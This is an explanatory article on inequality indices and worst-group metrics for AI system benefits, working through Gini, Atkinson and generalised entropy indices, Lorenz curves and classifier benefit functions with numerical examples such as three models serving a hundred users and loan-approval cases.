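# Inequality indices and worst-group metrics for the distribution of AI system benefits

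## What is being distributed, and among whom?

Developers usually report how well an AI system serves its users as a single average. A speech recogniser that gets 95 per cent of words right on average might get 98 per cent right for nine speakers in ten and only 68 per cent for the remaining tenth, whose accents were rare in its training recordings. Inequality indices and worst-group metrics describe the differences that such an average hides. An inequality index, which economists developed for incomes, condenses the whole spread of results into one number, which is zero when everyone fares equally well. A worst-group metric reports performance only for the group the system serves least well. Before computing either, evaluators have to decide what benefit the system distributes and who counts as receiving it.

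### From outputs to a list of benefits

An AI system's output may be a transcript, a diagnosis, or a yes or no to a loan application. To study how the benefits of such outputs are distributed, an analyst gives each person a number, called their benefit, that expresses how well the output serves them. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps for classifiers, which sort cases into categories. Let yᵢ be the true outcome for person i, say 1 if a borrower would repay and 0 if not, and let ŷᵢ be the system's prediction. A benefit function turns each pair (yᵢ, ŷᵢ) into a benefit bᵢ. For n people, this gives a list of benefits b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, whose average is μ.

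*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses the simplest rule, which assigns a benefit of 1 to a correct prediction and 0 to a wrong one. The mean benefit is then the system's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right. Other rules count a granted loan as a benefit whether or not the applicant will repay.

Two models can provide the same average benefit but distribute it differently. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares a hypothetical model that gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8 with another that gives them 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2. The average is 0.8 in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the average would have no reason to prefer either model. But under the second, the worst-served person gets less than half of what the best-served person gets.

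### Groups and partitions

Analysts often care about groups more than individuals, for legal reasons among others. A group is a set of people the analyst counts together, usually because they share a sensitive feature such as race or gender. A partition divides the population so that everyone belongs to exactly one group. A dataset can be partitioned by gender or by age, or more finely by gender, age and race together, which gives groups such as young white women. A group's benefit is the mean of its members' benefits. A list with one entry per group is therefore a list of averages and, like the overall average, it can hide individuals whom a system serves terribly. Ten such people will not show up in the list if they are spread evenly across the groups.

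Whether a classifier treats groups equally can depend on what counts as the benefit, as a small example from Speicher and colleagues shows. Two classifiers each decide on ten people, in groups of two, four and four, and each approves five of the ten. Classifier C₁ approves exactly half of every group. Classifier C₂ approves one of the two, one of the four in the next group, and three of the four in the last. If approval is the benefit, both classifiers have a mean of 0.5, but only C₁ treats the groups equally. If a correct decision is the benefit, C₁ treats them very unequally. It is right about both members of the smallest group, one of the next four people and three of the last four, so its accuracy ranges from 0.25 to 1.00 across the groups.

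A dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, started much of the research on fairness in algorithms. Many American states and localities use COMPAS to help with decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that it erred about equally often for Black and white defendants. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, ProPublica also found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often wrongly labeled white defendants low-risk. A table of accuracy by race would have shown very little of this difference, because the overall error rates were similar.

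### Training for the average

The usual way of building a predictive model has the average built into it. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, with higher values for worse predictions. In the plainest version, the 0–1 loss, a mistake costs 1 and a correct prediction costs 0. Training is a search through a class of possible models for the one with the lowest average loss on examples whose outcomes are already known:

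average loss = (1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

With this loss, the average is one minus the accuracy. (In practice developers mostly train on smoother losses, which give partial credit for being nearly right, but they average those too.) Every example has the same weight, so a group influences the result in proportion to its size. The search can neglect a small group without anyone intending harm, because that group's errors often add little to the average.

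### Three models for a hundred users

Suppose 100 people use a system, with 70 in group A, 20 in group B and 10 in group C. Each person makes many requests, and their benefit is the share of those requests that succeed. For simplicity, assume everyone in a group has the same success rate. The developer can choose among three models.

| | Group A (70 users) | Group B (20 users) | Group C (10 users) | Mean | Worst group |
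|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Model 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The mean weights each group by its size. For Model 1, it is (70 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.50) / 100 = 0.84. If each failed request counts as a loss of 1, the three models' average losses are 0.16, 0.18 and 0.35, so ordinary training selects Model 1.

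Group C has little effect on that choice. A gain of one percentage point for group A raises the mean as much as a gain of seven points for group C. If Model 1 failed the ten users in group C on every request, its mean would still be 0.79, far above that of Model 3. If Model 2 replaced Model 1, group A would lose 3.5 successes and group C would gain 1.5, on average, each time all hundred users made a request.

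Judging by the worst group gives a different answer. Model 1 ranks last with a worst-group score of 0.50, and Models 2 and 3 tie at 0.65. The tie is a little odd, since Model 2 is better than Model 3 for 90 of the 100 users and worse for nobody.

Someone who cares only about equality has to choose Model 3, the only model under which everyone fares the same. Users would be unlikely to vote for it. Moving from Model 2 to Model 3 makes groups A and B worse off without benefiting group C, which philosophers call levelling down.

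Model 3's perfect equality also depends on the assumption that each user makes many requests. If each user made just one, about 65 people would have a benefit of 1 and about 35 would have 0. The three groups would still have the same expected rate, but individual benefits would be far from equal.

### Welfare functions

The mean, the minimum and a measure of equality rank the three models differently, but a developer must still choose one model. Economists approach such choices with a welfare function, which ranks lists of benefits by giving each list a single score. Heidari and colleagues describe the conditions economists usually impose on this function. The score should rise if everyone becomes better off and stay the same if two people swap benefits. A person whose benefit is the same in two lists should not affect which list ranks higher. Together with continuity, these conditions imply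 that the welfare function can be written as a sum, w(b₁) + w(b₂) + … + w(bₙ), but they leave the shape of w open.

If w(b) is b, welfare is the total benefit and Model 1 ranks first. If w(b) is the square root of b, an extra bit of benefit adds more to the score when it goes to someone who has little. The three models then score 91.4, 90.5 and 80.6. Model 1 still leads, though by less, so a mild concern for the badly served does not change the ranking. A more sharply curved w would put Model 2 ahead. In the extreme case, only the worst-off position counts, and the rule becomes maximin, which ranks options by how good their worst-off position is. Leximin, a related rule, breaks ties by comparing the next-worst positions, and would rank Model 2 above Model 3.

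Unlike an inequality index, a welfare function depends on the total benefit as well as how equally it is shared. Heidari and colleagues compare a model that gives five people 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. The first model is better if only equality counts. But under the second, one person gets 0.02 less and the other four each get at least 0.10 more, and the paper's proposed welfare measures rank it higher.

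### Four things that can be unequal

The word "benefit" has so far covered quite different kinds of goods, and a system that distributes one evenly can distribute another very unevenly.

The good that the three models distribute is prediction quality. It is the natural thing to measure for systems that provide information or carry out a task, such as translation, search or face recognition. It also matters in medicine, where *Fairboard* (2026), a framework for assessing healthcare models, takes each model's performance on each patient and computes seven inequality measures from health economics, including the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index.

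Favourable decisions come from systems that allocate something, such as loans or release on bail. The person concerned and the public may want different things from these decisions. A defendant would rather be labelled low-risk, accurately or not, but Speicher and colleagues point out that society at large has an interest in accurate labels. As the ten-person example showed, an auditor who counts approvals measures a different distribution from one who counts correct decisions.

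Exposure is how much attention a system directs towards a person or their work, for instance through the order of search results. It is scarce because only one result can be at the top of the page, whereas a speech recogniser can improve for one speaker without getting worse for another. The benefit of a ranking therefore depends on a person's position relative to everyone else. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) applies economists' inequality indices to a related kind of benefit, people's access to knowledge and their standing as sources of it. The indices show whether authority is concentrated among a few people when computed over individuals, and can show whether people of a certain identity are marginalised when computed over group totals.

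Use of AI includes both who has a system and how often they use it. Tests of prediction quality tend to miss this, because someone who never uses a system generates no predictions to score. Suppose five of the ten people in group C stop using Model 1 because it fails them half the time. The mean among the remaining 95 users rises from 0.84 to about 0.86, so the system appears better because people it served poorly have left. If those five are counted as zeros, the mean falls to about 0.82. Equal use is also a doubtful target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* observes that equal incomes may not be a valuable goal when some people need more income than others. The same applies to captions and translation, which some people need all day and others hardly ever.

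None of the four is quite what people ultimately care about. *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (Dalton, 1920) makes this point by comparing income to rain. A farmer minds uneven rainfall because it reduces his crop, and an economist should mind uneven incomes because they reduce welfare. Accuracy is likewise closer to a cause of welfare than to welfare itself. It counts a mistranslated menu and a mistranslated prescription as one error each, although the mistranslated prescription can do more harm.

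### Where the measures came from

Inequality indices are much older than AI systems. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini introduced his index in a 1912 book, and *The origins of the Gini index* (Ceriani and Verme, 2012) counts 13 formulations of it there. Dalton added a test for any such measure, which is that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person that does not reverse their positions must reduce measured inequality. Gini was unpersuaded by the talk of welfare and replied that Italian writers had set out to measure the inequality of incomes and wealth. *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017) recounts the exchange. In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson sided with Dalton on the main point, arguing that every index implies a judgement about whose position matters most. He devised a family of indices in which the user has to state that judgement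 as a number, as *Anthony Barnes Atkinson* (Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright, 2018) explains. A year later the philosopher John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice*, which held that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He meant the lowest income class, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. That class is not necessarily the group that a piece of software serves worst. Both lines of thought reached machine learning around 2018. Until then, research on fair algorithms had mostly defined conditions that a system either meets or fails. Speicher and colleagues wanted to measure which of two unfair systems is more unfair, and they adopted the economists' indices on the ground that the principles behind them, including Dalton's rule on transfers,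 suit the benefits of an algorithm as well as they suit incomes.

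## How do the Gini, Atkinson and generalised entropy indices work?

Economists have agreed on a handful of conditions, called axioms, that an inequality measure should meet. Many formulas meet them, including the Gini coefficient, the Atkinson index and the generalised entropy index. These formulas often rank two AI systems the same way, but their rankings sometimes differ because they are sensitive to different parts of the distribution.

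### Five axioms

Anonymity requires inequality to stay the same when users swap benefits. If three users have benefits of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, changing these to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 leaves inequality unchanged. An index computed over individuals therefore doesn't show who has the lowest benefits. If a speech recogniser fails ten people, the index is the same whether or not they share an accent.

Population invariance requires measured inequality to stay the same when every user is duplicated, which here gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. Without this property, an evaluator could not compare inequality between a test on 500 speakers and a test on 50,000.

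The Gini, Atkinson and generalised entropy indices are all scale invariant, so multiplying every benefit by the same number leaves them unchanged. The list 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 is as unequal as the original, even though each user has lost half their benefit. This axiom is more open to dispute than the others. Someone could instead hold that inequality stays the same when everyone gains the same amount, say 0.1 each. Scale-invariant indices fall in that case, because the gaps shrink relative to the mean. Ebert's *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* credits the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's 1976 papers, which raised this question, with prompting much of the later research on what inequality means.

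The transfer principle is Dalton's rule, also named after the economist Arthur Pigou. If 0.1 moves from the user with 0.8 to the user with 0.4, the list becomes 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and inequality must fall. The amount moved must be less than half the gap between the two users, so that they do not change places. Users cannot actually give each other accuracy, but the transfer is a way to compare two lists with the same total.

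Some popular measures fail this test. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* (Foster, Seth and colleagues, 2013), a World Bank handbook, gives the example of a measure that compares only the highest income among the poorest tenth with the lowest income among the richest tenth. If these incomes are $100 and $2,000, the gap is 95 per cent of the larger income. If the poorest person then gives $20 to the person on $100, the gap shrinks to 94 per cent, so measured inequality falls even though the poorest person has become poorer.

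Finally, an index must be zero when everyone has the same benefit, as with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6.

### Lorenz curves

The Lorenz curve often shows which of two distributions is more unequal before anyone chooses an index. It ranks people from the worst served to the best served and plots the share of the total benefit that goes to the bottom 10 per cent, the bottom 20 per cent and so on. If everyone benefits equally, the bottom 10 per cent get 10 per cent of the benefit, and the curve is a straight diagonal. Otherwise it sags below the diagonal.

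In the example of the hundred users, group C is the bottom tenth. Under Model 1, when each user makes one request, its members have 5 of the 84 successes, or 6.0 per cent. The same calculation gives the other points.

| Users, worst served first | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 10% (group C) | 6.0% | 7.9% | 10% |
| Bottom 30% (groups C and B) | 25.0% | 27.4% | 30% |
| All users | 100% | 100% | 100% |

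Model 2's curve lies above Model 1's everywhere between the two ends, so every index that satisfies the five axioms must be lower for Model 2. To see why, we can multiply all of Model 1's benefits by 0.82/0.84, which gives both models the same mean and, by scale invariance, does not affect inequality. Group A's rate is now 0.879, group B's 0.781 and group C's 0.488. To reach Model 2's distribution, group A has to give up 2.00 units of benefit, 1.62 to group C and 0.38 to group B. Each transfer goes from better-served to worse-served users without reversing their order, so each must reduce inequality.

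Such a series of transfers exists whenever one Lorenz curve lies above another. If the curves cross, no such series exists, and the axioms alone do not determine which distribution is more unequal.

A Lorenz curve contains only shares, so a model with a higher curve is not necessarily better overall. Foster and colleagues also describe a generalised Lorenz curve, which multiplies each share by the mean. If one generalised curve lies above another, welfare is higher under every welfare function in which extra benefit always raises the score, but raises it less the more a person already has. The generalised curves of Models 1 and 2 cross, with Model 2 higher at the bottom tenth (0.065 against 0.050) and Model 1 higher at the full population (0.84 against 0.82). This is why a mildly curved welfare function put Model 1 first and a sharply curved one would put Model 2 first.

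### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is the average absolute gap between two people drawn at random, divided by twice the mean:

G = (1 / (2n²μ)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |bᵢ − bⱼ|

The double sum runs over all n² ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves. In Model 1, a random pair has one user from A and one from C with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.14, and their gap is 0.4. A pair from A and B has probability 0.28 and a gap of 0.1, and one from B and C has probability 0.04 and a gap of 0.3. Pairs from the same group have no gap. The average gap is 0.056 + 0.028 + 0.012 = 0.096, and dividing by 2 × 0.84 gives a Gini of 0.057. The same calculation gives 0.029 for Model 2.

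The Gini is also twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal, which is the definition in the World Bank technical note *Inequality measures and their decompositions*. The further the curve falls below the diagonal, the larger this area and the higher the Gini.

Another way of writing the index shows the value judgement in it. Draw two users at random and record the lower of their two benefits. Over many draws, the average of these lower benefits falls short of the mean by exactly half the average gap, so

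G = 1 − (average lower benefit of a random pair) / μ

For Model 1, the average lower benefit is 0.84 − 0.048 = 0.792. Foster and colleagues call this average the Sen mean, after the economist Amartya Sen, who used it as a measure of welfare. It is a weighted average of everyone's benefits, with the largest weights going to the worst served. With four people, the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from the lowest benefit to the highest.

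### The Atkinson index

Dalton had already tried to base an inequality index on welfare. Sattinger (2019) describes his measure as one minus the ratio of average utility to the utility of the average income. If utility is the square root of benefit, average utility under Model 1 is 0.9137 and the utility of the mean benefit is 0.9165, so Dalton's index is 0.0031. But utility has no natural zero. Adding 1 to everyone's utility changes nobody's situation and leaves the welfare ranking of the models the same, yet it lowers Dalton's index to 0.0015.

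*On the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson, 1970) avoids this by converting welfare back into units of income, or here of benefit. The equally distributed equivalent, written b*, is the benefit which, if everyone had it, would be judged as good as the actual distribution. With the square-root function, b* for Model 1 is 0.9137², or 0.835. Adding 1 to everyone's utility leaves b* where it was, because the 1 appears on both sides of the comparison. The Atkinson index is the share by which b* falls short of the mean:

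A = 1 − b*/μ

It remains to choose the function w that turns a benefit into a contribution to welfare. The earlier conditions on welfare functions left its shape open, but Heidari and colleagues cite a theorem that nearly fixes it. If rescaling everyone's benefit must never change which of two lists ranks higher, w has to be a power or a logarithm. Atkinson's version is

w(b) = b^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or ln b when ε = 1

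where ε, the inequality aversion, says how much more an extra bit of benefit counts when it goes to someone who has less. If one person has half the benefit of another, a small gain for that person counts twice as much at ε = 1 and four times as much at ε = 2. At ε = 0 all gains count the same, b* equals the mean, and the index is always zero. Solving w(b*) = average of w(bᵢ) gives

b* = (average of bᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

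At ε = 1, b* is the geometric mean, and at ε = 2 it is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. For Model 1 the geometric mean is 0.829 and the harmonic mean 0.814, so the Atkinson index is 0.013 at ε = 1 and 0.030 at ε = 2. An evaluator with ε = 2 therefore considers the model as good as one that serves everyone at a rate of 0.814, about 3 per cent below the actual mean. As ε grows without limit, b* approaches the lowest benefit.

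When Atkinson used the index to rank countries by income inequality, the ranking depended heavily on the value of ε he chose. According to Aaberge and colleagues, Kolm had independently put forward similar ideas.

### The generalised entropy index

The generalised entropy index starts from the axioms instead of from welfare. Cowell (2008), in *Inequality*, an article for an economics dictionary, covers both ways of arriving at an index. First divide each benefit by the mean, which takes care of scale invariance. The resulting ratios bᵢ/μ average 1. Then apply a function that curves upwards and take the average. With such a function, spreading the ratios out always raises the average, so the transfer principle holds. Choosing a power function gives

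GE(α) = (1 / (nα(α−1))) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

Subtracting 1 makes the index zero at equality, and the factor α(α−1) keeps it positive otherwise for every α. The power function lets total inequality split exactly into between-group and within-group parts, which is the main reason Speicher and colleagues chose this family.

The United Nations' Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) lists 0, 1 and 2 as the most common values of α. At α = 2 the formula simplifies to half the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Model 1 has a standard deviation of 0.12 and a mean of 0.84, so GE(2) = ½ × (0.12/0.84)² = 0.0102.

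At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but it approaches a definite limit in each case:

GE(0) = average of ln(μ/bᵢ)

GE(1) = average of (bᵢ/μ) × ln(bᵢ/μ)

GE(0), the mean log deviation, is the logarithm of the mean benefit minus the average logarithm of the benefits. This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean. GE(1) is the Theil index, named after the econometrician Henri Theil, and the family gets its name from this index's link to entropy. In information theory, entropy measures how evenly a total is divided into shares. If sᵢ is person i's share of all benefit, the entropy is −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, which reaches its maximum of ln n when all shares are equal. The Theil index is that maximum minus the actual entropy.

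### The three models compared

The following values treat each user's benefit as the success rate of their group.

| Index | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.057 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0 |
| GE(0), mean log deviation | 0.0133 | 0.0030 | 0 |
| GE(1), Theil | 0.0116 | 0.0028 | 0 |
| GE(2) | 0.0102 | 0.0027 | 0 |

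The indices rank the two models in the same order, as they must given the Lorenz curves, but they differ on how much more unequal Model 1 is. Every gap between two groups in Model 2 is half the corresponding gap in Model 1. The Gini, which averages gaps, is therefore roughly half as large for Model 2, while GE(2), which averages squared distances from the mean, is roughly a quarter as large. Saying that one system is "four times as unequal" as another means little without naming the index.

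These numbers are all small because most users have similar success rates. Foster and colleagues use a more unequal example, with four incomes of $2,000, $4,000, $8,000 and $10,000. The Gini index for these incomes is 0.292, and the Atkinson index is 0.162 at ε = 1 and about 0.32 at ε = 2.

### How Atkinson's ε relates to α

The Atkinson and generalised entropy formulas both raise benefits to a power and take the average. The powers are the same if α = 1 − ε. In that case each index can be calculated from the other:

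A = 1 − [1 + α(α−1) × GE(α)]^(1/α), for α below 1 and not 0

A = 1 − e^(−GE(0)), for α = 0 and ε = 1

The Atkinson index rises whenever the corresponding generalised entropy index rises, so the two rank any set of systems in the same order. For Model 1, the mean log deviation of 0.0133 converts to an Atkinson index of 0.013.

The correspondence fails at α = 1, where the matching ε is 0 and the Atkinson index is zero for every distribution. At α = 2 the matching ε is −1, which makes w(b) proportional to b², so an extra bit of benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who already has a lot. The "equivalent" for Model 1 would then be 0.849, which is above the actual mean and would treat inequality as an improvement. GE(2) is still a proper inequality index because it satisfies all five axioms. But it has no inequality-averse Atkinson counterpart, so an evaluator cannot read it as the share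 of benefit that inequality wastes. This matters for AI because Speicher and colleagues used α = 2 in their experiments.

### Where each index is most sensitive

Suppose the developer of Model 1 could take a small amount of benefit from group A, spread across all its members, and divide it equally among the members of either group B or group C. Both transfers reduce inequality, but giving to group C reduces it more, and how much more depends on the index.

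| Index | Reduction from giving to C, relative to giving to B |
|---|---|
| Gini | 1.3 times |
| GE(2) | 4.0 times |
| GE(1), Theil | 5.0 times |
| GE(0) and Atkinson, ε = 1 | 6.4 times |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 8.4 times |

For GE(2), the effect of a small transfer is proportional to the gap between giver and receiver. Group A is 0.4 ahead of group C and 0.1 ahead of group B, so a small transfer from A to C reduces the index four times as much as the same transfer from A to B. With a lower α, or a higher ε, a transfer across the same gap changes the index more when it happens lower in the distribution, while an α above 2 gives more weight to transfers near the top.

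The effect of a transfer of a given size on the Gini depends on how many people rank between the giver and the receiver. If the hundred users are ranked from worst to best served, group C is centred on the 5th percentile, group B on the 20th and group A on the 65th. A is 60 percentiles from C and 45 from B, so a transfer from A to C lowers the Gini only about 1.3 times as much as an equal transfer from A to B. Group C's success rate does not affect this ratio as long as C stays last.

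Economists call an index transfer sensitive if a transfer from a badly off person to a poorer one reduces it more than an equal transfer between two better-off people the same distance apart. According to Foster and colleagues, the Atkinson index and generalised entropy with α below 2 have this property, but the Gini and GE(2) do not. Their handbook motivates the idea with incomes of $100, $200, $10,000 and $20,000. A $20 transfer from the second person to the first raises the poorest person's income by 20 per cent, while the same transfer from the fourth person to the third raises the third person's income by 0.2 per cent.

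The Gini falls by the same amount for both transfers, because giver and receiver are neighbours in the ranking each time. The mean log deviation falls about 77 times as much for the transfer between the two poor people as for the one between the two rich people. GE(2) falls about 125 times as much for the transfer between the two rich people, because the gap between them is much wider. A developer worried about users at the very bottom would find it hard to defend using GE(2).

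### When the curves cross

Two more imaginary systems show how these differences can affect a ranking. Each has four users and a mean of 0.7. System P fails one user badly and gives the other three equal rates, while system Q serves one user perfectly and gives the other three a mediocre rate.

| | System P: 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | System Q: 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bottom quarter | 14.3% | 21.4% |
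| Share of the bottom half | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Share of the bottom three quarters | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.086 | 0.048 |
| Gini | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| GE(2) | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| GE(3) | 0.028 | 0.034 |

The Lorenz curves of P and Q cross at the halfway point. P is more unequal by the Atkinson index and Q by GE(3), while the two tie on the Gini and GE(2). All of these indices satisfy the five axioms, so the disagreement is about whether one person far below the rest is worse than one person far above them.

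For most purposes in AI evaluation that question is easy to answer, because a user whom a system fails 60 per cent of the time has grounds for complaint, while never failing another user harms nobody. Accepting transfer sensitivity as a sixth axiom gives a definite answer. Foster and colleagues report that if two Lorenz curves cross once, and the distribution whose curve is higher at the bottom has a coefficient of variation no larger than the other's, every transfer-sensitive index rates that distribution less unequal. Q meets both conditions, so all of these indices rate it less unequal.

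The Gini and the Atkinson index can also disagree about whether inequality has risen or fallen. The handbook's example has six people with incomes, in thousands of dollars, of 4, 5, 6, 7, 14 and 16. The 4 then becomes 3.4, the 5 becomes 6.1 and the 7 becomes 6.5, which leaves the total unchanged. The Gini falls from 0.282 to 0.280, while the Atkinson index at ε = 1 rises from 0.127 to 0.132. The poorest person has lost 15 per cent of their income, but the Gini still shows an improvement because the incomes just above theirs have moved closer together.

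### The dispute over the Gini

The main criticism of the Gini is that it weights people by rank and not by how well or badly they fare. In a group of four, the worst-served user has a weight of 7/16 whether their success rate is 0.4 or 0.1. In an Atkinson index with ε = 2, a small gain for that user counts 16 times as much at 0.1 as at 0.4, relative to the same gain for anyone else. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) points out that the Gini also has an equally distributed equivalent, based on weights that depend on rank. So someone who reports a Gini is making a judgement about whose benefit matters most, which they cannot adjust and may not know they are making.

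Weighting by rank is reasonable if people mind how many others are ahead of them. Charles et al. (2022), in *The Gini Index*, discuss a tradition of treating inequality indices as sums of these feelings of disadvantage. That makes some sense for incomes, which neighbours can compare. The argument is weaker for AI systems, because users of a speech recogniser, for example, rarely know how well it works for anyone else.

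A second criticism is that the Gini can fall when inequality inside a group rises and nothing else changes. In the six-income example, the three people whose incomes changed can be treated as a group with a constant mean income. The Gini within that group rises from 0.125 to 0.129 and the other three incomes stay the same, yet the Gini for all six people falls. This cannot happen with Atkinson or generalised entropy indices.

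The Gini nevertheless has several advantages. It is the average gap between two users divided by twice the mean, which is easier to explain than a power mean. It also takes the whole distribution into account, unlike measures that compare two percentiles. Almost all governmental and international bodies use it to summarise income inequality, as Charles et al. note. Atkinson's index remains largely confined to specialist economics, which *Comparing Income Distributions* describes as regrettable. In practice, the choice may matter less than the examples above suggest, since IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality* finds that the common indices generally agree when used to compare countries.

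The Gini also works better when some benefits are zero. If even one user has a benefit of zero, the geometric and harmonic means are zero, and the Atkinson index takes its maximum value of 1 for any ε of 1 or more, whatever the other users' benefits. The mean log deviation becomes infinite. The Gini, the Theil index and GE(2) all stay finite, though GE(2) has no fixed upper limit. If one user in a hundred has all the benefit, GE(2) is 49.5 and the Gini is 0.99.

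A measured success rate of zero can result from too little testing. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows how hard it is to estimate a geometric mean when one group's success rate is close to zero. Suppose a system always succeeds for one group and succeeds 4 per cent of the time for another group of the same size. If an evaluator runs ten tests on the second group, there is about a two in three chance that the system will fail all of them. An evaluator who then treated the group's success rate as zero would report an Atkinson index of 1 at ε = 1, when the true value is 0.62. The Gini would be off by much less, at 0.50 instead of 0.46. Errors in measuring outcomes for the worst-served people have a large effect on any index that responds strongly to those outcomes.

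## What counts as a benefit when a model makes a prediction?

An inequality index turns any list of benefits into a number, regardless of what the benefits represent. The choice of benefit function therefore matters at least as much as the choice of index. It can determine which of two systems rates as more unequal. With one published benefit function, a lender can reduce measured inequality by approving every applicant.

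### A number for each kind of prediction

Suppose a lender's model predicts whether each applicant will repay a loan, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the lender approves only applicants with a prediction of 1. A true positive is an approved applicant who would repay, and a false positive is an approved applicant who would not. A true negative is a refused applicant who would not have repaid, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have. A benefit function for this model only has to assign a number to each of these four cases.

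Speicher and colleagues use this fact to translate existing definitions of fairness into benefits. Most of these definitions require some rate to be the same for every group. A dash in the table means the definition excludes the people in that column.

| Fairness notion | True positive | True negative | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal approval rates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
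| Equal false positive rates | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| Equal false negative rates | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| Equal share of mistakes among approvals | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| Equal share of mistakes among refusals | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| Individual measure | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

"Benefit" has an odd meaning in some of these rows. The measure for equal false positive rates includes only applicants who would not repay, and it assigns them a benefit of 1 for being refused, though they would probably not consider refusal a benefit. The measure for equal approval rates assigns the same refusal a benefit of 0.

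The last row is the paper's own proposal, which compares what each person gets with what they deserve:

b = ŷ − y + 1

A correct prediction gives a benefit of 1, a false negative 0 and a false positive 2. In the earlier example of ten people, classifier C₁ makes two mistakes of each kind, so its benefits are two 0s, six 1s and two 2s, and its GE(2) is 0.2. Classifier C₂ makes three of each kind and has a GE(2) of 0.3. Each value is half the classifier's error rate. This happens whenever the two kinds of mistake are equally common, because the mean benefit is then 1.

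The formula treats the recorded outcome y as what the person deserves. If a dataset records arrests instead of crimes, for example, the formula treats a wrongly arrested defendant as deserving a high-risk label.

### Why should an undeserved favour count double?

Heidari and colleagues justify this kind of function by reasoning that a benefit should express how far someone's outcome is above or below the one they deserve, so a false negative must have the lowest value and a false positive the highest. Correct predictions fall in between, and a true positive may be worth more than a true negative.

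This ordering makes sense for bail, where a wrongly released defendant is better off than a rightly detained one. The harm falls on other people, who are not in the list. The ordering is more doubtful for loans, since someone who borrows money they cannot repay may end up worse off than if the lender had refused. For a medical test that leads to surgery, the ordering is wrong, because a healthy patient who has an unnecessary operation has not received twice the benefit of one whom the doctors correctly sent home.

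Even a correct ordering of benefits doesn't determine which numbers to use. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that other values are possible and that the choice depends on the context. They add 1 in the formula because many inequality indices cannot handle negative benefits, and a false negative would otherwise have a benefit of −1.

The constant added to ŷ − y affects the results. Suppose a strict model wrongly refuses 10 of 100 applicants and a lenient model wrongly approves 18 of 100, with every other prediction correct. The table gives GE(2) for three sets of benefits, all of which rank outcomes in the order that Heidari and colleagues require. The first adds 1 to ŷ − y, and the second adds 2. The third uses one of their example functions, ln(1 + e^(ŷ−y)), which is always positive and so needs no constant.

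| Benefit of a false negative, a correct prediction and a false positive | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.056 | 0.053 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| 0.31, 0.69, 1.31 | 0.015 | 0.044 |

The strict model is slightly more unequal with the original values, but the lenient model is more unequal with the other two. An evaluator could get either answer by changing a constant that has no ethical meaning.

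The original values also give the two kinds of mistake different weights. Ten false negatives among 100 people give a GE(2) of 0.056, while ten false positives give 0.037. The variance of the benefits is the same in both cases, but false positives raise the mean and false negatives lower it, and the index divides by the square of the mean. Many people would agree that a wrongful refusal is worse than an undeserved approval, but the ratio of about 1.5 between them results from the formula rather than from a decision about how much worse it is.

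### Approving everyone

Example A.1 in the appendix to Speicher and colleagues' paper gives an extreme case of this, in which a model cannot tell 100 applicants apart and 10 of them would repay. The most accurate policy is to refuse everyone, which is right 90 per cent of the time. It leaves 10 people with a benefit of 0 and 90 with a benefit of 1, so GE(2) is 0.056. If the lender approves everyone instead, 10 people get 1 and 90 get 2. GE(2) falls to 0.012, although only 10 per cent of the decisions are right.

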